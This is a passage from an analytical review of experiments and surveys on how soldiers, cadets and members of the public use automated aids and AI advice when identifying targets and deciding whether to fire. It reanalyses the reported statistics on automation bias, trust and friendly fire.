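An aid can influence identification without labelling targets as friendly or hostile. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave 28 soldiers an aid that highlighted people in an immersive virtual scene. The soldiers had to find each target and decide whether it was friendly or hostile, with and without the aid, in simulated daylight and at night. The aid was more likely to highlight hostile targets in one condition, more likely to highlight friendly targets in another, and equally likely to highlight either in a third.

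When a detector highlights enemies more often than friends, a highlight is also evidence that a person is hostile. Suppose a scene contains 50 hostile and 50 friendly people, and the detector highlights 90% of the hostile ones but only 60% of the friendly ones (all invented figures). It highlights 45 enemies and 30 friends, so 60% of the highlighted people are hostile. Of the 25 people it doesn't highlight, 5 are hostile, which is 20%. A highlight is meant to show only that somebody is there, but a user who knows about this bias should require less evidence before calling a highlighted person hostile, and much more before calling an unhighlighted person hostile.

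The soldiers found more targets with the aid, especially at night. They were better at identifying highlighted targets than targets they found themselves, perhaps because the highlight gave them more time to look. Their cutoff for highlighted targets moved in the direction of the detector's bias, but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the ideal cutoff, and it is common when people have to adapt to changes in how likely each answer is.

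How much this matters depends on the detector's bias and where it is used. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling users about any known bias, which might bring the cutoff closer to the ideal. But the type a detector favours in one setting may be rare in another. If 90 of the 100 people were friendly, the same detector would highlight 9 enemies and 54 friends, so only 14% of highlighted people would be hostile. A soldier who had learned in the first setting to treat a highlight as a warning would then endanger allies.

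Modern image-recognition systems can easily acquire this kind of bias, for example by learning from far more pictures of enemy vehicles than of friendly ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, and users may not know there is a bias to disclose.

### Accurate aids and late ones

The remaining Canadian experiments used a modified commercial shooting game. In the first of two experiments in their 2011 report, Bryant and Smith tested 24 volunteers: defence research staff, students and people from local universities. Each volunteer guarded a checkpoint in the game while friendly and enemy soldiers walked past one at a time. The volunteers could tell the two sides apart by uniform, weapon, way of walking and whether the soldier was aiming a rifle. Shots that landed within about a metre of a soldier counted as an attack on that soldier.

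Participants in pilot studies worried so much about killing friends that they fired too rarely. The researchers therefore told the new participants that the enemy planned to attack an orphanage and that they had to stop every enemy who passed. This story made missing an enemy worse, so it partly explains how readily the participants fired.

Every participant worked under three conditions: without an aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF, and with a hand-held map. The IFF lit a blue lamp for a friend and stayed dark for an enemy. The map showed each friendly soldier as a blue dot, which armies call blue-force tracking. Both aids increased hits and reduced false alarms, and neither was significantly better.

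The aids also affected response bias. Participants were reluctant to fire without an aid, less reluctant with the IFF, and somewhat too ready to fire with the map. (Bryant and Smith's graphs show readiness to fire as a positive number, the reverse of the usual convention.) The difference between the aids may not be stable, since participants in the second experiment were not too ready to fire when they used an up-to-date map.

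In the first experiment, both aids worked perfectly and there were no civilians, so a dark lamp or a missing dot always meant that the target was an enemy. No fielded transponder can identify enemies with certainty. The experiment shows that people can benefit from a very good aid, but it provides little evidence about how they would use a mediocre one.

The second experiment tested the effect of a delay in the map. Another 24 volunteers did four blocks of trials, though the researchers later excluded one for poor performance. The map was up to date in the first and last blocks, but in the middle two it showed where friendly soldiers had been 10 seconds earlier. The researchers mentioned this delay only before the third block.

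Hits stayed above 90% throughout, but false alarms rose sharply in both delayed blocks. Warning people made no detectable difference. False alarms returned to about their starting level when the map was up to date again. Ten seconds is a short delay compared with those of real tracking systems, which according to Bryant and Smith typically lag by several minutes.

The warned block always came after the unwarned one, so habits from the earlier block may have carried over. But the extra practice should have made the warned participants better, and it didn't. Perhaps the warning didn't give them enough usable information. Someone who knows that "unknown" is right 80% of the time knows how much weight to give it, but someone who knows that a map is 10 seconds old has to work out where a walking soldier would have been then, or ignore the missing dot and go back to looking at the uniform.

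Bryant and Smith describe the result as a strong bias towards firing, with no significant loss of sensitivity. This can mislead, because if the hit rate really stayed constant while false alarms rose, participants must have become worse at telling the two sides apart as well as readier to fire. In a hypothetical case where hits stay at 95% while false alarms rise from 5% to 20%, sensitivity falls from 3.3 to 2.5 and the cutoff moves from 0 to −0.4. The participants' sensitivity scores varied too much for the statistical test to detect the loss.

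The difference affects the choice of remedy. The late map gave people false evidence by showing no friend where a friend stood. Telling them to be more cautious about firing would spare some friends but let more enemies through, whereas updating the map faster would reduce both mistakes. If the delay had instead made people too willing to fire, an officer could have told them to hold back.

### When appearances are unreliable

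A soldier who doubts an aid needs some other evidence to fall back on. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, used the same game without any aid to test what happens when that evidence is unreliable too. (The report lists 30 participants, but the degrees of freedom in its statistics fit 24.)

Participants saw ten blocks of 20 figures, half of them friendly. Four features distinguished the sides: the uniform's colour, the type of rifle, the direction of walking, and whether the figure paused. In the first and last blocks, every figure had all four features of its own side. In each of the other eight blocks, two friends or two enemies had one feature that belonged to the other side, such as a friend in the enemy's olive uniform.

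Participants hit more than 80% of enemies in every block and shot 15% to 25% of friends. Neither this false-alarm rate nor sensitivity differed significantly between blocks. The hit rate varied somewhat and was highest when two friends walked towards the participant, as enemies normally did. It was lower in three blocks, two of which gave enemies a friend's uniform or rifle.

According to the report's summary, participants became considerably stricter when friends had uncertain features and slightly less strict when enemies did. The results support this less strongly than the summary suggests, since none of the altered blocks differed significantly from the first block in response bias, and the report's discussion describes the differences as small.

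The experiment was also unlikely to find a large effect on friendly fire, because only two of the ten friends in a block ever looked unusual. If participants normally shot 15% of friends, shooting both unusual ones every time would have raised the rate for the block to 32%. A much weaker response would be hard to see in the average, because Bryant and Smith analysed whole blocks and not the two unusual friends separately.

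Expectations also have some influence. Bryant describes an experiment by Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin (2008), in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met friends, neutral people and enemies. A written briefing before each block either mentioned a general threat or didn't. The reservists reported more enemies after a threatening briefing. They did not identify significantly more of the real enemies, but they made slightly more false alarms, with borderline significance. The briefing seems to have made them readier to see an enemy without helping them recognise one. Soldiers briefed this way would already be inclined to see an enemy when an aid showed "unknown".

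### Tired drone operators

US Army researchers later tried to study trust with people who do a similar job for a living. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) recruited 22 qualified operators of the Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. The operators spent an hour in the Army's simulator, searching for an important person in an area full of civilians. They also tested a simulated system that alerted them to the positions of enemy armoured personnel carriers, by looking at each position and reporting whether a vehicle was there. The alerts were 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the rest, and all the errors were false alarms.

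Two standard questionnaires showed no difference in trust between the groups. (The paper reports one of these results as t = 3.0 with p = 0.77, which are inconsistent, though t = 0.30 would fit.) Two individual questions did show a difference. Operators with the better system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. But picking out individual questions when the full scales show no difference makes a chance finding more likely.

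Wilson and colleagues expected a large effect, of about one standard deviation, and planned for 34 participants. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted recruitment, and they found an effect of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. They concluded that their method of changing trust had not worked. The task may partly explain this, because an operator who has to check every alert through a camera has little need to decide how far to trust the system.

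The gap in trust between the better and the worse system was larger among more tired operators. After the mission, operators rated how fatigued, sluggish and worn out they felt, and the researchers grouped them into three levels of fatigue. The gap was 0.4 points among the least tired, 1.4 in the middle group and 5.0 among the most tired. Tired operators seemed to trust a good system more and a poor one less, which goes against the common worry that exhausted people will accept any advice from a machine. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which people controlling several drones also depended less on an unreliable aid as they grew tired.

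The evidence for this is weak. Dividing 22 people between two systems and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average, so one or two unusual operators could create the pattern. The researchers also couldn't assign fatigue levels. Everyone took part in the evening after a working day that had begun at about 05:30, and nobody agreed to come on a day off, so there was no rested group for comparison. And because participants rated their fatigue after the mission, the system may have affected the ratings. An hour of responding to false alarms could both tire operators and reduce their trust in the system.

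The study also recorded how often operators clicked on the system's suggested targets, but the results include only ratings, not hits or false alarms. They therefore don't show whether the operators who most distrusted the poor system checked its alerts more carefully than anyone else or stopped looking at them.

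## Simulated engagement decisions with automated advice

Most of the combat identification experiments asked people to identify targets. Other researchers have built simulations in which people decide whether or how to attack, and in some of these an automated aid recommends what to decide. Two recent results appear to conflict. In one, people usually gave up their own judgement when a robot disagreed. In the other, labels on a screen had no detectable effect on whom military cadets shot.

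### The cockpit experiments

This research began in aviation, with no weapons involved. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and 100 events required them to press a button. For half the students, an aid announced the events and recommended what to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

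Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses and those without it gave 83.7. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The 1999 abstract's claim that people without the aid performed better is true only of those 12 events. In air defence, six wrong attacks could easily outweigh 11 extra correct responses.

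The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Low trust on a questionnaire therefore does not guarantee that someone will catch an aid's mistakes, especially while busy with another task.

### Facts or a recommendation

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had eighteen participants perform a "sensor-to-shooter" task, choosing which friendly unit should fire at which enemy unit. One aid supplied information relevant to the choice, and three others recommended a decision, some more directively than others. The aids were more reliable in one of the two conditions.

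When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When the more reliable aids were wrong, accuracy fell more if they gave a recommendation than if they gave only information. When the less reliable aids were wrong, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. Recommendations probably did more harm because they let people skip comparing the options, a step in which they may notice that something doesn't fit. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the underlying data. However, every target in their task was an enemy, so a wrong choice wasted a shot but did not kill a civilian.

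Cummings studied a similar problem with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight when a more urgent target appears. She found evidence of automation bias when an aid recommended a single course of action. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she also warns that algorithms are brittle because their designers can't anticipate every condition, and that their advice may mislead in a situation nobody planned for. In an experiment she published with Stephanie Guerlain in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, and their performance fell significantly at 16. An aid that lets one person control more missiles may therefore leave that person less time to check its advice in unforeseen situations, when checking is most needed.

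### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to automated advice when they can't tell that it is worthless. Participants imagined they were operating an armed drone. On each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. Every photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

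After the participant answered and gave a confidence rating, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, each half the time. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible, and participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was right.

| | 135 students, in person | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
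| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to kill or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The drop in accuracy of about 20 points applies only to trials on which the robot disagreed. People almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so their accuracy over all 12 trials fell by roughly half as much. (The online figures don't quite fit together. If 65% of first answers were right on the disagreement trials, and people had changed right and wrong answers equally often, final accuracy would have been 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that people changed wrong answers more often, which should have made it higher still. First answers were probably better than average on those trials.)

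Judged by the robot's record, this was clear misuse, but the participants had no record to consult. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believed that had good reason to switch. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. This is doubtful, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 65% of the time on four or five trials out of 12, close to the six on which this one disagreed.

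People who kept their answer after a disagreement had started out more confident than those who changed it (66 versus 49 on a 100-point scale, among the students). Participants were also more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, so they were more easily persuaded to spare a target than to kill it, even though they had been warned in the instructions that letting enemies go would also lead to civilian deaths.

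The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than its projected image. Online, people changed 68% of their identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed, and 65% when a machine that didn't look human disagreed through a text box.

### Cadets who shot at cameras

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two sessions held in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a remote gun with a mouse. In one series of clips, a stranger with a rifle or a camera approached a friendly soldier. In the other, a stranger with a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The trainees' orders allowed them to fire only after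 positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels like those image-recognition software produces. The labels were wrong in some of these clips, and the researchers had warned the cadets that they might be. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on how often cadets made the right decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets relied on their own eyes, but if so, they often misjudged what they saw. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper clips of the first series, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only 29% of the time when he had a camera. In the blurrier clips, the figures were about 82% and 14%. Cadets therefore usually decided to shoot when he had a camera. Accurate labels could have prevented many of these errors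 but apparently didn't. In the second series, cadets were right about 95% of the time, so labels could have improved their decisions only slightly.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the labels. Based on a rough calculation from the standard errors for the sharper clips in the first series, correct labels could have raised the share of right decisions by as much as 18 percentage points, or lowered it by as much as 12, compared with wrong labels.

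### Why the two results differ

The small sample can't explain the whole conflict. Assuming that students' first answers were equally good whether the robot's advice was right or wrong, the results of the robot experiment imply that about 91% of their final answers were right when the advice was right and about 34% when it was wrong, a difference of 57 points. The Australian experiment could have missed a modest effect but probably not one that large.

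| | Robot experiment | Australian experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the moment of decision | Identifying symbol gone | Person and object on screen |
| Form of the advice | "Enemy" or "ally", after a first answer | Labels on objects, during the clip |
| Warning that the aid could be wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback on accuracy | None | None reported |
| Participants | Students and online adults | Military cadets |

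Dobos and colleagues think their warning may have made cadets ignore the labels. But people still followed the robot after it gave a similar warning about itself, so the warning alone is unlikely to have had that effect. Feedback didn't differ between the experiments either, as far as the published accounts show. The use of a talking robot also doesn't explain much, because the text box did well too.

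The most likely explanation is that the cadets could still see the target, while a person trying to remember a symbol has only a fading impression to compare with the advice. The confidence ratings in the robot experiment support this, since people who were more confident in what they had seen kept their answers. The cadets could be confident and still be wrong, and many evidently felt sure that a camera was a weapon.

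A much smaller experiment also tentatively suggests that explicit advice has less influence when the target is in plain view. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023), 14 people fired at robots and drones on a screen while a human, a robot or a computer voice gave directives that might be wrong. The five ordinary students largely ignored the directives, while the soldiers and officer trainees waited to hear them in full. Accuracy was at least 93% regardless of the source of the directives. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants and the targets were so easy.

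The form of the advice probably matters too. The robot gave participants the answer to the question they faced. Cadets who saw a label on a rifle still had to work out whether its owner was hostile, and they had been briefed that civilians in the area carried weapons. This matches Rovira and colleagues' finding that, when an aid was usually right, wrong information did less damage than a wrong recommendation.

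Participants in the robot experiment also had to answer the same question again straight after hearing the disagreement, which gave them an obvious opening to change their minds. Judging first could in principle protect people from copying an aid, but it didn't stop these participants from doing so. The cadets never had to respond to a label. Their training may also have played a part, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other differences in either experiment. Testing cadets with the vanishing symbols and students with the video clips would help to separate them.

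If visibility is the main cause, the risk depends on the job. A gunner watching a vehicle through a camera is more like the Australian cadets and may ignore good advice. An analyst deciding who is inside a building often can't see the occupants, and so is more like the students with the robot.

### Live ammunition, simulated deaths

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army trial with real ammunition at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside a separate crewed vehicle. Four crews each completed seven gunnery engagements. Three crews reached the qualifying score in 20 of their 21 combined engagements. The least experienced crew reached it in three of seven, because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

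The soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training on the automated functions. The operators of the robotic vehicles rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 out of 7 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.5. The gunners also rated the vehicles' self-driving poorly although they hadn't used it, perhaps because they had picked up the operators' opinion.

The soldiers had reasons for caution, so this may not have been disuse. The vehicles were early prototypes that had technical faults and had to drive slowly in autonomous mode. The gunnery scores can't show whether it was disuse, because no crew ran the course under orders to use the automation fully. The scores also measured how quickly crews found and destroyed targets, not how crews responded to wrong advice about whether to fire.

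Even with live ammunition, the soldiers weren't deciding whether to kill anyone. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes vivid by showing participants pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike, and participants reported taking the task seriously. Believing that somebody will die might make people check a machine's advice more carefully. It might also make them readier to follow the advice, because they could then share the blame with the machine. Dobos and colleagues, citing Cummings, call this second response "moral buffering". Simulations can't show which response is stronger, and experimenters can't ethically stage a situation that would.

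Asking people what they would do is no substitute for observing their decisions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. It reports that participants often doubted the robot's moral understanding, and that none mentioned following it blindly. Yet the students in the cockpit experiment underrated their aid and still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. People may also resist a machine's moral advice but defer to its advice about what a photograph shows.

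Automation also fails far more often in simulations than a good operational system should. The cockpit aid failed on 12 events in 100, within about an hour of flying, and the robot's advice was no better than chance. An operator might use a real system for months before it makes a serious mistake, and by then might have stopped checking. The error rates from these experiments are therefore a poor basis for forecasting wrongful deaths. Comparisons within a single simulation, such as between giving operators facts and giving them recommendations, are more likely to apply to real systems.

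### Accountability, training and a second crew member

One proposed remedy is to tell people that they will have to justify their performance. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. Similarly, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation made fewer automation-related errors.

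Careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the second finding doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors. Professional pilots are also already accountable for their flying every day, so an experimenter's reminder may add little. Evidence from other groups is more favourable. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, cites experiments from 2000 and 2017 in which accountability improved performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat test in which 52 students worked with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time.

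Engagement decisions depend heavily on which errors people have to answer for. Gunners have a reason to hold back if they expect an inquiry only after friendly fire, and a reason to shoot if they expect blame only for letting an attacker through. Either expectation could reduce one kind of error and increase the other without improving how gunners use the aid.

Skitka tested training and crew size together in a second cockpit experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. One group was told that checking the aid's instructions was optional, and a second that it was required. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average (43%), compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third relative to the first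 group, but it did not reduce omission errors. Neither an order to verify nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a significant difference.

Those lessons described the aid's failures, whereas a simulator can let trainees experience them. Other laboratory work suggests that a failure changes people's later behaviour more than a run of correct answers does. Instructors would have to choose the failure rate carefully, because a course in which the aid fails every few minutes could teach soldiers to distrust a system that seldom fails in service. Soldiers who had relied on the aid too much could then rely on it too little.

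A second crew member didn't help either. Students in the experiment missed about 31% of the six unannounced events on average. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 events on average. With 48 crews of each size, an improvement that large would very probably have been detected, but there was no significant difference between one-person and two-person crews.

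The pairs had some handicaps. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. Either student may also have made less effort because they believed the other was watching, which psychologists call social loafing. Trained crews with fixed duties might do better, although Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which two-person crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of error. Both students also looked at the same screen and waited for the same aid to prompt them. A fairer test would give the second crew member a separate source of evidence and the power to stop the action.

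## Survey experiments with the public and with military cadets

In a survey, researchers can put a simpler version of the decision to thousands of people in several countries, whereas a simulator gives detailed evidence about a few dozen. They can still vary the advice at random, so they can test whether changing it changes people's answers. Surveys are weaker at explaining why groups differ, because researchers can't randomly assign people to know about AI or to attend a military academy.

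### The aircraft task

The best-known survey task of this kind comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants see a picture of an aircraft and decide whether it belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide lists three features to look at: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Participants practise on five pictures with no time limit and learn after each one whether they were right.

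Ten test rounds follow, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. The first five are easier because all three features are at least partly visible. In the other five, one feature is completely hidden, so nobody can fully check the answer.

After the participant's first answer, a team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, recommends an identification. The researchers describe this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The participant then keeps or changes the first answer. In about one round in nine, no advice arrives and the first answer stands.

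The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was right. If it was right half the time, as the design implies, it carried no information, and a user who knew this would have had no reason to follow it. Participants didn't know this and could judge an adviser only by its description and by how well its answer matched what they had seen.

### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2022. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, exposure to AI, and experience of programming and using AI applications. They expected complete novices to avoid AI advice, people with a little knowledge to rely on it too much, and well-informed people to fall in between. They drew this hypothesis from the Dunning–Kruger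 effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The headline result fits. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least background to 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures come from a regression in which b is the background score:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b².

If the constant is set to give 20% when b is 0, the formula peaks at 25% when b is about 0.42 and falls to 16% when b is 1. But the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for a complete novice. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, where the fitted curve is still rising. The unadjusted averages start to fall earlier, from around the mean score of 0.23, which gives the theory some support. The evidence that a little knowledge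 makes people readier to take an AI's advice is still much stronger than the evidence that a lot of knowledge makes them less ready.

Switching also includes people who accepted a useful correction, so it is not the same as automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn separately examined people who had done badly during practice. Among those in this group who switched between a right and a wrong answer, the share who ended up right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests better judgement and not just less reliance, though again few people had much background.

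People who had failed every practice round changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. This makes sense, because someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by deferring to the AI. Describing the AI as well tested raised the share of answers people changed by less than two percentage points overall, but it had more influence on people who already trusted AI in general.

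### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 45% of those invited completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

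In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

The cadets also switched more often when the adviser's testing was complete (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. Since the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the cadets' response to the adviser's testing status is the best evidence in the study that they used the information they had. The well-tested adviser wasn't designed to be right more often, but the cadets had no reason to suspect that.

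### How the rounds were counted

The figure of 45% is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about 45% of rounds. That makes roughly 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the published total of 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 519, and the published total is 516. Random advice should contradict the first answer only about half the time, so the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed.

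Assuming that half the advice was right, the published counts work out as follows:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds with wrong advice (assumed) | 796 | 258 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | 18% | 8% |
| Rounds with correct advice (assumed) | 796 | 258 |
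| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 45% | 44% |
| As a share of rounds with correct advice | 90% | 89% |

This is why the rates of automation bias are 18.2% and 8.3% in Kahn and colleagues' regression, which uses only rounds with wrong advice. The regression counts the same behaviour over about half as many rounds. These higher figures better measure how often wrong advice misled people.

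The last row doesn't measure the rate of aversion, because a participant who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI recommended the same one would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. Someone who ignored every recommendation would score about 50% for aversion and zero for automation bias, whatever they thought of machines. So it means little that "aversion" was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

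The similar rates could also hide a difference between the groups. During practice, the public was right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If each group's first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, the public started with a wrong answer in about 382 of the rounds with correct advice, and the cadets in about 59. The public then corrected 78 of these wrong answers (20%) and the cadets 29 (49%). By this estimate, the cadets were better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

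These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. If the cadets had received correct advice in ten fewer rounds, their figure would fall to about a third. The same assumptions imply that the public accepted wrong advice more readily than correct advice (35% against 20%), which is odd. If the public's first answers were right 65% of the time, both of those rates would be 28%. The cadets' figure could still be higher than the public's, but only the original data could confirm this.

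(Kahn and colleagues also give two overall switching rates for each group: 23% and 11.6% for the public, and 14% and 6.5% for the cadets. They don't explain the difference. The higher rates may include people who changed their answer after the adviser had agreed with them, which would suggest careless answering.)

### Whether military education explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and exposure to AI may have protected them. A simpler explanation is that the cadets could do the task, while the public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing.

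People with the same opinion of the AI should respond differently to its advice if their own accuracy differs. Suppose everyone believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and that its mistakes are independent of their own. When it disagrees with someone who is right 52% of the time, there is a 68% chance that the AI is right, so that person should switch. For someone who is right 77% of the time, the chance is only 41%, so that person should keep their own answer. By this standard, the public switched too rarely, since the counts in the table imply that they did so in only about 28% of disagreements. More skilled participants could also more easily notice how often the advice was wrong.

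After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.39 times the public's. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill, because half of all people who guess will get at least three right. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the effect of skill.

AI knowledge is not a convincing explanation either. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the background index and the matched public 0.25, which Kahn and colleagues take to mean that the cadets were further along the curve towards good calibration. But the curve fitted to the 2022 survey peaks at about 0.42, so people with the cadets' average background should switch more than almost anyone else. This comparison is approximate because Kahn and colleagues gave the quiz more weight in the new index. Background also didn't predict who followed wrong advice in the regression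 on both groups, although that regression tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve.

The groups differed in other ways. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets were 72% male and had volunteered through a course at their own academy. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became much more familiar in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising a wing doesn't depend on technology, which is true of the first answer, but the second depends on what people think of AI. Training all the cadets to the same standard on the aircraft, then testing them before and after an AI course, would isolate the effect of the education much better.

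The task also leaves out errors of omission, in which someone overlooks an aircraft because the AI failed to flag it. Such errors were common in the cockpit experiments, but they couldn't occur here because an adviser either made a recommendation or was unavailable, and when it was unavailable participants couldn't revise their answers.

### What officers say they trust

When asked about AI in general, the cadets were more worried than the public about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. The cadets still scored slightly higher on the overall trust index (0.61 against 0.59), but they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. In the regression, the index did not predict who followed wrong advice.

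The larger survey's evidence is mixed on whether trust and behaviour go together. Horowitz and Kahn report that people with more favourable views of AI switched more often after AI advice. But these views have a negative coefficient in all four regressions they ran on AI advice, significant at the 5% level in one. Unless the scale is reversed in those regressions, the relationship depends heavily on what else the analysis controls for.

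Surveys of more senior officers have mostly measured stated trust. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that American service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gives a fuller account of an experiment he ran in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its generals and admirals from the ranks of these mid-career and senior officers.

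He used a conjoint design, which shows people several invented options with randomly combined features and estimates how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army had adopted in a large war, and rated each from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". The descriptions varied in nine ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest effects included these:

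| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties | Fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Some human control | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

These are changes in officers' average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25, so only civilian casualties moved the average by more than a step. The type of platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference. When officers rated the same description twice, their answers agreed 87% of the time, so the ratings were not careless.

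Some comments come close to stating the thresholds and the weights on different harms that the theory of ideal use requires. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% before trusting a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Another would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

The results don't test whether service members defer uncritically to machines, although Lushenko argues that they contradict this claim. The officers knew how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had killed. A crew looking at a label on a screen doesn't know either. An officer may distrust a system known to kill hundreds of civilians and still accept a wrong label from one that seems reliable. The scenario also doesn't mention advising leaders on strategy, although Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions.

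### Approving strikes on an AI's information

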